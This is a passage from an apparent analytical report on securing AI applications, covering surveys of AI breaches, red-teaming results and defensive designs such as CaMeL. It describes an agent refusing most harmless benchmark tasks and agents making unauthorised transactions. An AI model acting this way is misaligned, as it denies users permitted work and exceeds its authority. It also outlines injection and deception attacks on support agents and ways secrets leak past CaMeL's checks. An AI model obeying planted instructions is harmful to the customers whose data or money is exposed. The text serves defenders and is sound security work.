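The reply fits OpenAI's case best. Only OpenAI could fix its sign-in system, and it confirmed a fix about 14 hours after Hacktron's first report, two days before Discourse had its own fix ready. The repair would have been the same if the researchers had done everything by hand. But libheif is in much other software, and rootxharsh and colleagues traced it to Slack, Meta and GitHub's product for large companies, among others. Organisations that run their own Discourse forums had to rebuild them whether or not they used AI, which is consistent with the reply's claim that the general duty to keep software up to date falls on everyone.

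Even here the two duties affect each other. A flaw that Opus 4.8 couldn't reliably exploit became usable overnight when a better model came out, so attackers' use of AI gives a deployer less time to make its own repairs. OpenAI also had to know where its application ended. It paid the researchers $6,500 for the sign-in flaw but pointed out that its reward programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum, which Discourse hosts. That rule is reasonable for another company's servers, but it meant that the programme didn't invite anyone to test the forum as a route to ChatGPT accounts.

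The reply doesn't fit the Nx attack well, because it divides the work between the deployer and everyone else, which leaves out the company that made the tool. Nx had to repair its publishing process, and it did so by no longer using the kind of key that the attacker stole and by requiring a person to approve each release with a second proof of identity. But Nx hadn't deployed the coding tools, and some of the most useful protection was in the tools themselves. Only Google could decide that Gemini would stay in its working folder by default, and only a model's provider can train it to refuse. So it isn't quite right to call this just an AI-enabled attack that everyone should have been ready for, even if the tools had no flaw, as a defender of the distinction could argue.

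The victims also couldn't deal with the attack on their own. More than a day after GitHub took down the pages of leaked secrets, nearly 90% of the stolen GitHub keys in Wiz's data still worked. The figure fell to about 5% only after GitHub cancelled keys in bulk. Wiz warned over 50 large organisations directly, and the vast majority hadn't known that the attack affected them.

The reply has a different weakness when the attacker uses stolen access. Whoever holds a key is responsible for protecting it, including a company that has never offered its customers a bot. The holder can keep the key out of shared code, cap its spending and cancel it when usage jumps. A cap would stop a thief who sends 200,000 requests in two minutes, but may not stop one who works slowly. The holder might then lose a few hundred dollars while strangers lose their data, and those strangers have no way to cancel the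 key or know that it exists.

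## Whether attacks on AI applications are neglected, and why

A company neglects attacks on its AI application if it gives them less attention, and protects itself less, than its exposure calls for. Low spending alone doesn't show neglect, since a shop whose bot can only read the help pages may be right to spend almost nothing on defending it. A proper test of whether companies neglect these attacks would compare how often the attacks succeed and how much damage they do with what companies spend and which protections they have. Good figures exist for only part of this, and many come from companies that sell security.

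### The surveys

The most quoted figures come from the Ponemon Institute, which studies organisations that have had a data breach. IBM, which sells both AI and security products, sponsors the work and publishes it every summer. IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) and *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) present the last two years' results. Gartner (2025), which sells research and advice to businesses, surveyed people in charge of cybersecurity. The World Economic Forum, which runs the Davos meetings, surveyed a broader group that included chief executives, officials and academics for its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026).

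A fourth survey is a useful check on these three, because it uses a random sample and its sponsors have nothing to sell. It is DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from two British government departments. (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

| Survey | Who answered | Period | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | 600 organisations that had a data breach | Breaches from March 2024 to February 2025 | IBM |
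| IBM, 2026 | 602 organisations that had a data breach | Breaches from March 2025 to February 2026 | IBM |
| Gartner | 302 cybersecurity leaders in North America, Europe, the Middle East, Africa and Asia-Pacific | March to May 2025 | Gartner |
| World Economic Forum | 804 people in 92 countries, including 316 heads of security and 105 chief executives | 25 August to 1 October 2025 | The Forum, whose cybersecurity centre counts IBM, Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and Salesforce among its partners |
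| DSIT and the Home Office | 2,112 UK businesses, chosen at random | August to December 2025 | UK government |

In IBM's reports, the share of organisations with a breach of their AI models or applications rose from 13% in 2025 to more than 20% in 2026. Each report covered about 600 organisations, so a rise that large is probably not just chance. But more of the organisations may have had AI applications in 2026, so the rise doesn't show that the applications became easier to attack. In 2025 another 8% didn't know whether they'd had such a breach. If all of them had, the true figure was already 21%, and companies have only become better at noticing breaches.

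In Gartner's survey, 62% of organisations had faced a deepfake attack in the past year, 32% had faced an attack through the prompt of an AI application, and 29% had faced an attack on the infrastructure such applications run on. The last two figures may be lower partly because some organisations had no AI application to attack. If only half of them had one, 64% of that half would have faced a prompt attack, about the same as the rate for deepfakes.

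The wording of the question also matters a great deal. In *GenAI has broken traditional cybersecurity awareness*, Gartner analyst Alex Michaels (2026) cites another Gartner survey from 2025, in which deepfake attacks had "affected" 35% of organisations. Perhaps many companies have experienced a fake call but don't feel affected because it did them no harm. The 32% is similarly ambiguous and could include anything from a customer playing tricks on a bot to the theft of a database.

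The World Economic Forum's figures measure attention. The share of organisations that assess the security of AI tools before using them rose from 37% to 64% in a year. In the earlier survey, 47% of respondents named attackers' growing capabilities as their main worry about generative AI, and 22% named data leaks. A year later, 29% named attackers' capabilities and 34% named leaks. This doesn't necessarily mean that attention has shifted from AI-enabled attacks to attacks on AI applications, because a leak doesn't need an attacker. The Forum describes the worry about leaks as "unintended exposure and misuse of sensitive data", which covers an employee pasting a customer list into a public chatbot.

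### Why IBM's two headline figures can't be compared

According to IBM's 2026 press release, attackers used AI in "one in four malicious breaches", and "more than 20% of organizations" had a breach targeting AI models or applications. The first figure is a share of breaches and the second is a share of organizations, so comparing them doesn't show whether attackers use AI more often than they attack it.

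The first percentage is a share of malicious breaches, which exclude accidental ones, while the second is a share of all 602 organisations in the study. Which represents more cases depends on how many breaches were malicious. If each organisation had one breach and all were malicious, attackers used AI in about 150 breaches, compared with about 120 organisations that had a breach of their AI. If only half of the breaches were malicious, attackers used AI in about 75. A single incident can also count towards both figures, since an attacker can use AI to break into an AI application.

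*IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls* (Joos, 2026) gives average costs that confirm IBM's figures don't all cover the same set of breaches. Breaches cost an average of $6.04 million when the attackers used AI and $5.03 million when they didn't. Both averages are above IBM's overall average of $4.99 million, so the two groups together can't include every breach.

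Joos also reports that incidents "involving AI" cost an average of $5.33 million, against $4.70 million for the rest. For the overall average to be $4.99 million, about 46% of breaches must have involved AI, more than twice the share of organisations that reported a breach of an AI model or application. "Involving AI" must therefore cover more than breaches of AI models and applications, perhaps including incidents in which staff used AI tools without permission.

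IBM reported in 2025 that attackers had used AI in 16% of "breaches studied", but its 2026 figure is a share of malicious breaches. IBM calls the change a 56% increase, which matches a rise from 16% to 25%. Either the 2025 figure also covered only malicious breaches, or the increase compares two different groups.

Mistakes of this kind have already appeared in research papers. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026), a paper on enforcing AI policies, states that incidents involving companies' own AI models rose "from 13% to 21% of all breaches". IBM's figure was a share of organisations, not of breaches. A company with one breach of its chatbot and nine of other systems would count fully towards IBM's figure, even though only one in ten of its breaches involved AI.

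### Whether protection falls short

IBM reports that 92% of the organisations with a breach of their AI in 2026 lacked proper access controls for it, down from 97% the year before. Access controls are the rules and checks that determine who may use a system and what it may reach, including the authorisation checks a shop's order system should run. On its own, the 92% figure proves little, because most organisations without such a breach might lack the controls too.

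IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that only 40% of all the organisations used access controls on their AI models and data. Combining the two figures suggests that roughly 4% of the organisations with controls had a breach of their AI, compared with nearly a third of those without. Some of this gap may not be real, since a company that has just had a breach is likely to judge its controls harshly, and the two figures may come from differently worded questions. Better-run companies probably also have other protections that explain part of the gap. Still, it would take a large bias to account for an eightfold difference, so access controls seem to help, and most of these organisations lacked them.

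All the organisations in IBM's study had a breach of some kind, so they may be worse protected than most. They also seem to be much larger than the average firm. IBM puts the average cost of a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million. In the British survey, the median cost of a business's most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the most expensive 5% of cases started at £4,000. The British figures include many phishing emails that did no harm, so the two sources don't measure the same thing. But a small shop that based its security budget on IBM's average would spend far too much.

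The British survey gives the best evidence about ordinary firms. It found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices to manage the risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. The businesses with security practices made up about 7% of all businesses, while 21% of all businesses already used AI. So even if every business with these practices already used AI, roughly two thirds or more of the businesses using AI had no security practices for it.

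Part of this shortfall has little to do with AI, because many firms neglect cyber security in general. Only 30% of British businesses had carried out any risk assessment covering cyber security in the past year, and only 19% had trained their staff in it. Many of the firms using AI may also not have a chatbot. A firm that has "adopted some AI tools" may only use one to write letters. Some firms that do have a chatbot have been careful with it. One small business told the interviewers that its only AI was a "very restricted" website chatbot, which it compared to talking to the website.

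The British figure is much lower than the Forum's 64%, probably mainly because the Forum asked security chiefs and other senior people around the world, while most British businesses have fewer than ten employees. Even in the Forum's survey, about a third of organisations had no process for checking an AI tool before using it.

Attention to attacks on AI applications is growing quickly, at least among specialists. In June, Gartner (2026) listed AI application compromise and prompt injection among four critical threats, alongside deepfakes and attacks on the software supply chain, so it is hard to call these attacks overlooked. But there is fairly good evidence that protection is weak, and companies can talk about a danger for years before doing much about it. It is harder to judge whether the protection is too weak for the exposure, because none of these surveys measured how often attackers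 succeed against a given AI application.

### Confused words and vivid cases

If companies do protect their AI applications too little, the confused vocabulary that Schröer and colleagues described may be one cause. A company that mixes up the two kinds of attack might train its staff to recognise deepfakes and believe it has dealt with "AI security".

People still confuse attacks on AI applications with crime committed with AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives $6 million as the average cost of any data breach, but that is IBM's average for breaches in which the attackers used AI. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) mentions a public database of AI incidents that lists both Meta and the hackers who exploited one of its AI systems as deployers of that system. Neither error shows that confusion over terms led anyone to leave an AI application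 unprotected.

Older interviews suggest that many practitioners once gave these attacks no thought. Kumar and colleagues (2020) interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning, the broader technology behind today's language models. The organisations still focused on traditional security, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. The average company was probably even less prepared, because the sample left out startups and leaned towards organisations that cared a lot about security.

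A year later, the 15 practitioners interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) generally didn't distinguish attacks on machine learning from ordinary security problems. All thirteen who described a defence mentioned an ordinary one, such as passwords or encryption, but only eight of them mentioned one specific to machine learning. One interviewee wasn't sure what an attacker would gain.

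In 2021, it may have been reasonable to ask whether companies paid little attention to attacks on AI applications because the danger was small. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of 139 practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. Practitioners who expected to be targets were more likely to have defences, as we would expect if they were matching their effort to the danger.

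Today's developers know much more about these risks. For *The Perils of Agency* (2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who build agents for users, seven of them for customer support. Fourteen raised the risk that an agent would leak personal data or company secrets, and ten raised the risk that its tools and data would give attackers a new way in. A developer whose agent handled bank transactions wanted protection from prompt injection at "every step". All 35 had worked on reducing such risks, so they were probably better informed than most developers. Even so, ignorance explains neglect less convincingly among them than among the people interviewed in 2020.

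Vivid cases of crime committed with AI may also draw attention away from attacks on AI applications. A fake video call that costs a company US$25 million makes a better story than a missing authorisation check, and managers respond to stories. In the British interviews, organisations of every type and size mentioned large attacks they had seen in the news. But the share of businesses that train their staff was the same as the year before, so the news may have changed conversations more than behaviour.

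IBM's follow-on study seems to show a stronger effect. In May 2026 Ponemon surveyed the 602 organisations again, and 456 replied. Of these, 78% had heard about very capable new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. IBM reports that 85% planned to increase security spending after learning what such models could do, compared with 64% in the main study who planned to after their own breach. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) concludes that the threat of AI now motivates companies more than a past incident does.

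That conclusion goes further than the numbers support. The organisations that gave the second answer had both been through a breach and heard the news, so the 85% reflects both. The 146 that didn't reply may also have been less interested. If none of them planned to spend more, the share of all 602 would be about 64% at most, no higher than before. These figures also measure plans, which are easy to announce, rather than actual spending.

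The vivid-case explanation also requires money to go to the wrong place, and there is little sign that it does. More than half of the organisations in IBM's study planned to buy tools for AI security and governance after their breach, an 88% increase on the previous year. The Forum's respondents had become less worried about attackers' capabilities before Mythos appeared, when deepfake stories were already widespread. News about AI-enabled attacks probably affects budgets, but nobody has shown that it takes money away from protecting AI applications, and a frightened board might pay for both.

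### Unclear ownership and trust in suppliers

Several teams share responsibility for a support bot. The product team wants it to answer customers, the security team may hear about it late, and the team that runs the order system may not know that the system now gets requests from a model. If a check is missing, each team can reasonably think it was another team's job.

This explanation has better evidence, because some of the people involved describe it happening. In Lee and colleagues' interviews, 15 of the 35 developers described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One said he was "the tech guy" and that regulatory concerns were "not really my concern". Another developer's agent depended on a tool with a known vulnerability. Fixing it was "not a priority" for the team that had built the tool, so the developer's team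 had to look for workarounds.

*Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) reports similar attitudes to legal compliance. Some departments didn't want to be responsible for it and thought another department should make sure they complied. In IBM's 2026 study, only 19% of organisations coordinated their AI governance and security teams, according to Security Management. Even when an outsider reports a flaw, the company may lose the report, as Eurostar did while outsourcing its process for receiving them.

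Lee and colleagues studied one very large company, so their findings may not all apply to small deployers. A shop owner who installs a chatbot plugin, for example, has no other department to blame. The equivalent problem for small deployers is trusting the supplier.

The habit of relying on providers for security is old. Ten of Kumar and colleagues' 28 organisations bought machine learning as an online service, and some expected the provider to supply algorithms that could withstand attacks. In the 2025 interviews, some participants were still certain that the AI provider was ultimately accountable. The habit also extends well beyond AI. In the British survey, the most common answer about buying software, given by 38% of businesses, was that security wasn't a major concern because they bought from established companies. Only 15% formally reviewed the risks posed by their immediate suppliers.

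It's reasonable for a small shop to trust an established supplier, because the shop can't inspect a language model and a large provider knows far more about security. But Kaya and colleagues' tests showed that a provider's training helps much less when the plugin lets attackers forge the conversation. The model provider also can't know which orders a particular customer is allowed to see, so the shop or its chatbot vendor has to check that.

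IBM found similar rates of security incidents whether organisations used open-source AI or bought it from a vendor. It concludes that security depends on how companies manage their AI after deploying it. The finding is evidence against the idea that buying from a vendor solves the problem. However, companies that run open-source models themselves may have more technical skill to begin with, so vendors could be supplying safer products to less careful customers.

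Fourteen of the 35 developers at IBM also weighed risks partly by how robust they thought the model and its surrounding components were, giving a risk lower priority when they trusted those parts. One was less concerned about an agent inventing tool calls because his team's agents "don't hallucinate anymore". This trust can be a reasonable response to evidence, but it works better for errors than for attacks, because a model that rarely makes mistakes with honest customers may still fail against someone who keeps trying new wordings.

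*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) describes what this trust can lead to: developers often leave security to the model, through vaguely worded instructions, or to end users who can't fully judge the risks. The paper recommends ready-made protections that developers can add without becoming experts. That seems right, especially for small companies, since a plugin that is safe by default will protect more of them than advice to their owners will.

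### Pressure to launch

Security work delays a product and is invisible to customers. Twenty-two of the 35 IBM developers mentioned its engineering cost, ten mentioned competing business priorities and nine mentioned time pressure. One said that with few engineers available, the team "prioritized other functionalities first". *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study by Boenisch and colleagues, which similarly found that machine-learning practitioners in general put functionality before security.

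These numbers are counts of people who brought up a subject in an hour-long interview. Someone who didn't mention deadlines may still have had them, so 22 out of 35 people mentioning cost doesn't mean it is a problem in exactly 63% of teams.

IBM's surveys provide some evidence that companies have become less cautious. The share of organisations that required IT approval before anyone deployed AI fell from 45% in 2025 to 38% in 2026. Gartner analyst Christopher Mixter likewise warns that companies are deploying many AI tools, especially custom-built applications, before fully testing them (Gartner, 2026). But the Forum's figure for security assessments rose sharply. Both trends may be real, because the surveys cover different people and a company can drop the requirement for IT approval while its security team does more checks.

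Companies also rush out software that contains no AI. A medium-sized British firm adopted a new customer records system that didn't support two-factor authentication. The interviewee had pointed this out at the start, "but it still didn't stop us adopting it". Pressure to launch can explain why protection is weak, but it doesn't show that AI applications are more neglected than other software.

With agents, however, companies have an extra reason to put off security, because restricting an agent's tools makes it less useful. Two-factor authentication, by comparison, is annoying but doesn't make a customer database work any less well. Of the 35 developers, 12 described a trade-off between reducing risks and performance. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one of them said. A product manager who has promised that the bot will change delivery addresses will object if a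 developer removes that ability.

Some developers also gave higher priority to risks they didn't know how to fix. One ranked leaks of proprietary data near the top because there were so many ways to get an agent to leak and nobody fully understood how to stop them. Risks that were easy to fix sometimes seemed less urgent. If this is common, companies could end up studying prompt injection while putting off simple jobs such as adding an ordinary authorisation check.

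### Few public reports

Companies rarely announce attacks on their AI applications. Allmendinger and colleagues collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and compared them with 18,229 documents that 328 companies had filed with the US financial regulator, the SEC. They could match 1,901 incidents to filings from both before and after the event. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

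The filings do contain general warnings. They covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of "system failures", a category that includes attacks on AI systems as well as errors, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. Meta's annual report of 29 January 2026, for example, mentioned "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as a possible risk. A few weeks later Meta announced the support assistant that attackers used to take over Instagram accounts. The report had warned investors, but its wording was too general for another company to work out which check to add to its own bot.

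The filings rarely become more specific even after an incident. Only 1% of the incidents led to a revision that referred to the incident itself. The databases can't supply the missing detail because they depend heavily on the press. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) points out that the best-known database favours visible, newsworthy cases, whereas a company may quietly fix a security flaw or never detect the attacker.

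Companies may underprotect their bots because they never hear about attacks on other companies' bots. This fits the British interviews, in which news of large attacks prompted organisations to discuss security. But reports would also be scarce if there were few attacks.

IBM's figures make it harder to believe that attacks on AI applications are so rare. More than 20% of the 602 organisations in its sample, or over 120, had a breach of an AI model or application in a single year. Far fewer attacks with real victims are publicly documented. Either most such breaches stay secret, or many of the 120 are things that few people would call an attack on an AI application, such as a leak from a badly configured cloud account that happened to hold a model. The causes IBM lists suggest that some are of the second kind. Compromised connections, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27%, and cloud misconfigurations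 affecting AI for another 27%. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the published figures don't allow a more precise estimate.

Unclear ownership, trust in suppliers and pressure to launch have the most direct support of the six proposed causes, because practitioners give them as reasons why protections were late or missing. The shortage of reports is a plausible cause, but it is hard to distinguish from a shortage of attacks. Confused terminology and vivid deepfakes both exist, but the idea that either leads to unprotected bots is mostly guesswork.

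### The data that would settle the question

A better survey would count AI applications rather than organisations, because a company with forty bots has more chances of a breach than a company with one. Gartner (2026) comes close to this. It estimates that 9% of generative AI applications at large companies had at least five minor security incidents in 2025, and forecasts that the share will reach 25% by 2028. However, "minor security incident" could cover honest errors as well as attacks.

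The survey would need a random sample that includes companies with no known breach. The British government already surveys such a sample and asks who uses AI, so it could add a few questions at little cost. It could ask whether the business has an AI application that customers can use, and whether that application can look up private records, change them or spend money. It could also ask whether anyone outside the company got the application to do something it shouldn't have in the past year, and what that cost. Asking which protections were in place before the incident would keep companies from judging their controls with hindsight.

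Many companies couldn't answer the question about attacks because they don't keep the necessary records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a proposal for reporting security incidents that involve agents, recommends recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory, which tasks it passes to other agents, and where information crosses from a less trusted source to a more trusted one. If even a few hundred companies kept such records and shared the totals confidentially, the result would be better evidence than another opinion survey.

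The last thing to collect is a comparison between bots that can look up orders and the ordinary websites of the same companies. If the bots leak customers' records more often than the websites do, but get less security testing per record they can reach, then companies are neglecting them. If the bots leak less often, their small security budgets may be about right, and any extra money would do more good protecting the websites.

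## How far a company can protect an AI application

How much a company should spend on protecting its AI application depends on what the protection can achieve. AI applications need defences of their own if a well-built support bot is still easy to hijack, but a separate discipline for AI adds little if ordinary engineering can make the bot safe.

An AI application can have three layers of defence. The model provider can train the model to resist attacks, the deployer or its chatbot vendor can put guardrails around the model, and whoever builds the application can limit what the model reads and what its tools can do. Training and guardrails make an attack less likely to succeed, while the limits reduce the damage when one does.

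### Training the model to resist

The security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a public competition in March and April 2025 to test how well models resist attack. Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models, in 44 simulated jobs such as shopping assistant and medical clerk. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 of them, or about 3.4%, got an agent to break its deployer's policy. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they messaged the agent directly and in 27.1% when they planted instructions in material it would read.

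The organisers then tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models. With a single attempt per policy, each model broke between 20% and 60% of the policies. Within 10 to 100 attempts, most models broke nearly all of them. Larger and more capable models weren't consistently harder to attack.

These results are alarming, but in some of the simulated jobs the model was the only defence. The medical clerk could open the records of 100 patients, and only an instruction in its system prompt limited it to the current user's. An authorisation check would have made that leak impossible. The competition shows that instructing a model to follow a rule is an unreliable way to enforce it, but it doesn't show that patient records can't be protected.

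The same is true of the customer service agents that Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM tested in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025). They built an automated attacker that studied the company's policy, planned a deception and left out any fact that would get the request refused. For example, it might pose as a passenger with a non-refundable ticket and falsely claim to have bought insurance. They ran the attacker four times on each of 20 airline scenarios. Against an agent built on GPT-4o, it succeeded in 70% of attempts, and at least once in 17 of the 20 scenarios.

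A simulated customer who asked for the same forbidden things without any strategy succeeded in 42.5% of tries. Much of the problem was therefore that the agent didn't apply the rules reliably to anyone. A real airline also has records of who bought insurance, and if its cancellation system checked them, the passenger's lie about insurance would fail however convincing it was.

Nakash and colleagues also tested an online shop's agent that had to verify the customer's identity before doing anything sensitive. GPT-4o did much better here, and the attacker got past the rule in only two of 30 scenarios within four tries. With Qwen2.5, an open model, the attacker succeeded in 14.

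Those models are now old, and providers have since trained newer ones to resist injection. OpenAI does this with an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23% of the indirect ones, so the share of indirect attacks that worked fell from about one in 27 to one in 480.

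OpenAI's tests use the same kind of attacker that it trains against, so outside tests are more informative. Gray Swan tried 1,810 selected indirect attacks on Astra with its safeguards on. On average, the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeded was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from competitions held months before Astra's release, so an attacker who could adapt to Astra might do better. In June, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result until then on a Gray Swan benchmark.

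The results also depend heavily on what the model is doing, so a deployer can't assume that a score from one kind of work applies to another. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat, and the figure rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

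Training a model to be suspicious can also make it less useful. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks on a well-known injection benchmark. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark's setting with attacks. If so, it might refuse much less often in a real shop.

### Why a low success rate may still be unsafe

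Suppose one attempt in 200 succeeds against a support bot. This is close to Astra's result in Gray Swan's test, since an 8.5% chance within 15 attempts works out at roughly one success in 170 if every attempt is equally likely to work. Each attempt fails with probability 0.995. If the attempts are independent, all of 1,000 attempts fail with probability 0.995^1000, or about 0.7%. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

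1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99.3%.

The attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 139 attempts. If only one attempt in 10,000 succeeded, which is Astra's rate for direct attacks in OpenAI's own tests, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would still have a 9.5% chance. Lowering that chance to 1% would require a success rate of about one in 100,000.

Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the odds of the next. Real attempts aren't independent, because they resemble one another and some targets resist nearly everything. They would be roughly independent if each were drawn at random from a huge variety of attacks on the same unchanging bot. In the airline test, independent attempts with a 70% success rate would have broken 99% of the scenarios within four attempts, but the attacker broke only 85%. The gap is much wider for Claude Opus 4.6. At 17.8% per attempt,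 about eight independent attempts would have reached the 78.6% that attackers actually reached after 200.

The formula can also underestimate the risk to the defender. Attackers learn from refusals, so their chances may improve with each try, but the attacker in the airline test didn't learn between tries. Attackers can also reuse an attack that works. In the 2025 competition, attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so one success can endanger many companies that use similar models.

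A planted review has another chance to work each time a customer asks about the shoe. If it works one time in 200 and 1,000 customers ask, about five of them will get the attacker's answer.

How serious this is depends on what a successful attack achieves. A one-in-200 chance of getting a bot to write a rude poem is hardly worth worrying about. The same chance of downloading the whole customer database is unacceptable, because an attacker can use a language model to write 1,000 messages in an afternoon.

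### Guardrails around the model

Anthropic's safeguards reduced the chance that an attacker would succeed against Claude Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. That is a real improvement, but a company still shouldn't rely on the safeguards to protect a system connected to a bank account.

Filters often use a language model too, which an attacker can try to fool. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a filter that decides whether a customer's message is on topic. The filter makes one decision about the whole message, so an attacker can combine an on-topic question about furniture with an unrelated request and get both through.

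Reminding the model of the rules doesn't help enough either. Nakash and colleagues tried telling the agent that company policy outranked the customer, repeating the whole policy before every reply, and repeating only the relevant parts. The third method worked best, but the attacker still succeeded within four tries in more than 80% of cases, averaged over five models.

Another common guardrail is for the application to ask a person before it does anything important. OpenAI tested this in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant tests, and in 7.4% when it had a policy telling it when to ask the user. For Astra, the policy reduced the rate from 6.8% to 4.3%, but data leaks stayed about the same, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The policy is only an instruction to the model, so the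 model can fail to ask. It's safer for ordinary software to hold back a payment until the user presses a button. Even then, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired people approve things they shouldn't.

Some of the most useful guardrails are simple. If the bot lets each customer make only 20 attempts a day, an attacker with a one-in-200 chance of success per attempt has a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once that day, assuming the attempts are independent. He can open more accounts, but that takes effort and gives the company something to notice. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording which documents the model retrieved and where they came from, and checking that tools return the kind of data they should. If a field that should contain "yes" or "no" contains a paragraph of instructions, a simple program can reject it.

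### Limits on what the application can read and do

Limiting what an agent can do starts from the assumption that some attacks will fool the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers from IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, propose the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, all of which make the agent less flexible.

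| Design | How it works | What it costs or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | It can't handle requests that nobody planned for |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its steps before it reads anything untrusted | It can't add a step later, and planted text can still change what an email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can still get the wrong answer about itself |
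| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools; another, without tools, reads untrusted text | The reading model can still return false information |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the reading model | Much the same as for the dual model, and it is harder to build |
| Context minimisation | The application deletes the customer's message before the model writes its reply | The model may lose details that it needed for a good answer |

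One control can block many attacks. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) mapped ways of attacking a healthcare assistant and found that many passed through the same few points in the system. They used standard severity ratings and their own assumptions to estimate how easy each attack would be, so their result can guide where controls go but doesn't measure how well those controls work.

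The best-known strict design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025. It combines the dual model with a program written in advance. Suppose a salesperson asks an agent to send the newest lead a price list. The planning model receives only this request and writes a short program: fetch the newest lead, have the reading model find the email address in it, and send the price list there. If the lead contains an instruction to email all the other leads to someone, the agent can't carry it out, because the program has no step that fetches them.

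The reading model might still return the wrong address, so CaMeL labels each piece of data with its source and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension. Before the email goes out, ordinary software can check the labels and block a confidential file from being sent to an unauthorized address.

CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in published tests, but systems that use it get less work done. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models in systems where several agents work together. It cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, mostly by protecting older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that it might not resist stronger ones.

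In a separate test of ordinary tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data. If a CaMeL agent opens a file and the figures are in another file, it can open that one only if its program allowed for it.

Other comparisons found that protection reduced the number of completed tasks even more. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system let four attacks through and completed 59 tasks. SecureClaw's developers ran that comparison themselves and had to adapt CaMeL for it. Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) that turning on CaMeL's data-label checks halved the number of banking tasks it could do.

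Garby and colleagues also found two ways for secrets to get past those checks. CaMeL labels a value as secret if a step that depends on a secret changes it, but not if the step leaves it unchanged, which can be just as revealing. CaMeL also retries after a check blocks it. Each block can reveal a yes or no about the secret, so enough retries could reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues built a system with a computer-checked proof that it tracks these flows of information correctly. It let through two of 1,296 attacks on banking tasks and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its label checks turned off.

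A more basic limitation of CaMeL for a customer-facing bot is that it trusts the user. That makes sense for a salesperson's assistant, but a support bot's user may be the attacker. For customer service, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead suggest the action selector and context minimisation, with authentication to stop customers from accessing each other's orders.

### Redesigning a refund bot

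Suppose the shoe shop wants its bot to pay refunds. In a careless design, the refund tool accepts any order number, amount and payment card. Only the system prompt limits refunds to the customer's own orders, within thirty days and for no more than she paid. An attacker who gets the model to break these rules once can send himself any amount.

In a safer design, the model handles the conversation, and ordinary software or staff make every decision about money. The limits in the table are only examples.

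| Decision | Careless bot | Redesigned bot |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | The model believes what she types | The server reads her login token and asks for a second proof of identity before a refund |
| Which order? | Any number the model supplies | Only orders on her own account |
| Is a refund due? | The model applies the rules in its prompt | Software checks the delivery date, earlier refunds and whether the warehouse has received the shoes |
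| How much, and to whom? | Whatever the model writes | The price in the order record, paid to the original card |
| What is the most it can pay? | No limit | $100 per refund, $200 per customer each month and $2,000 a day in total |
| What about unusual cases? | The model uses its judgement | An employee decides |

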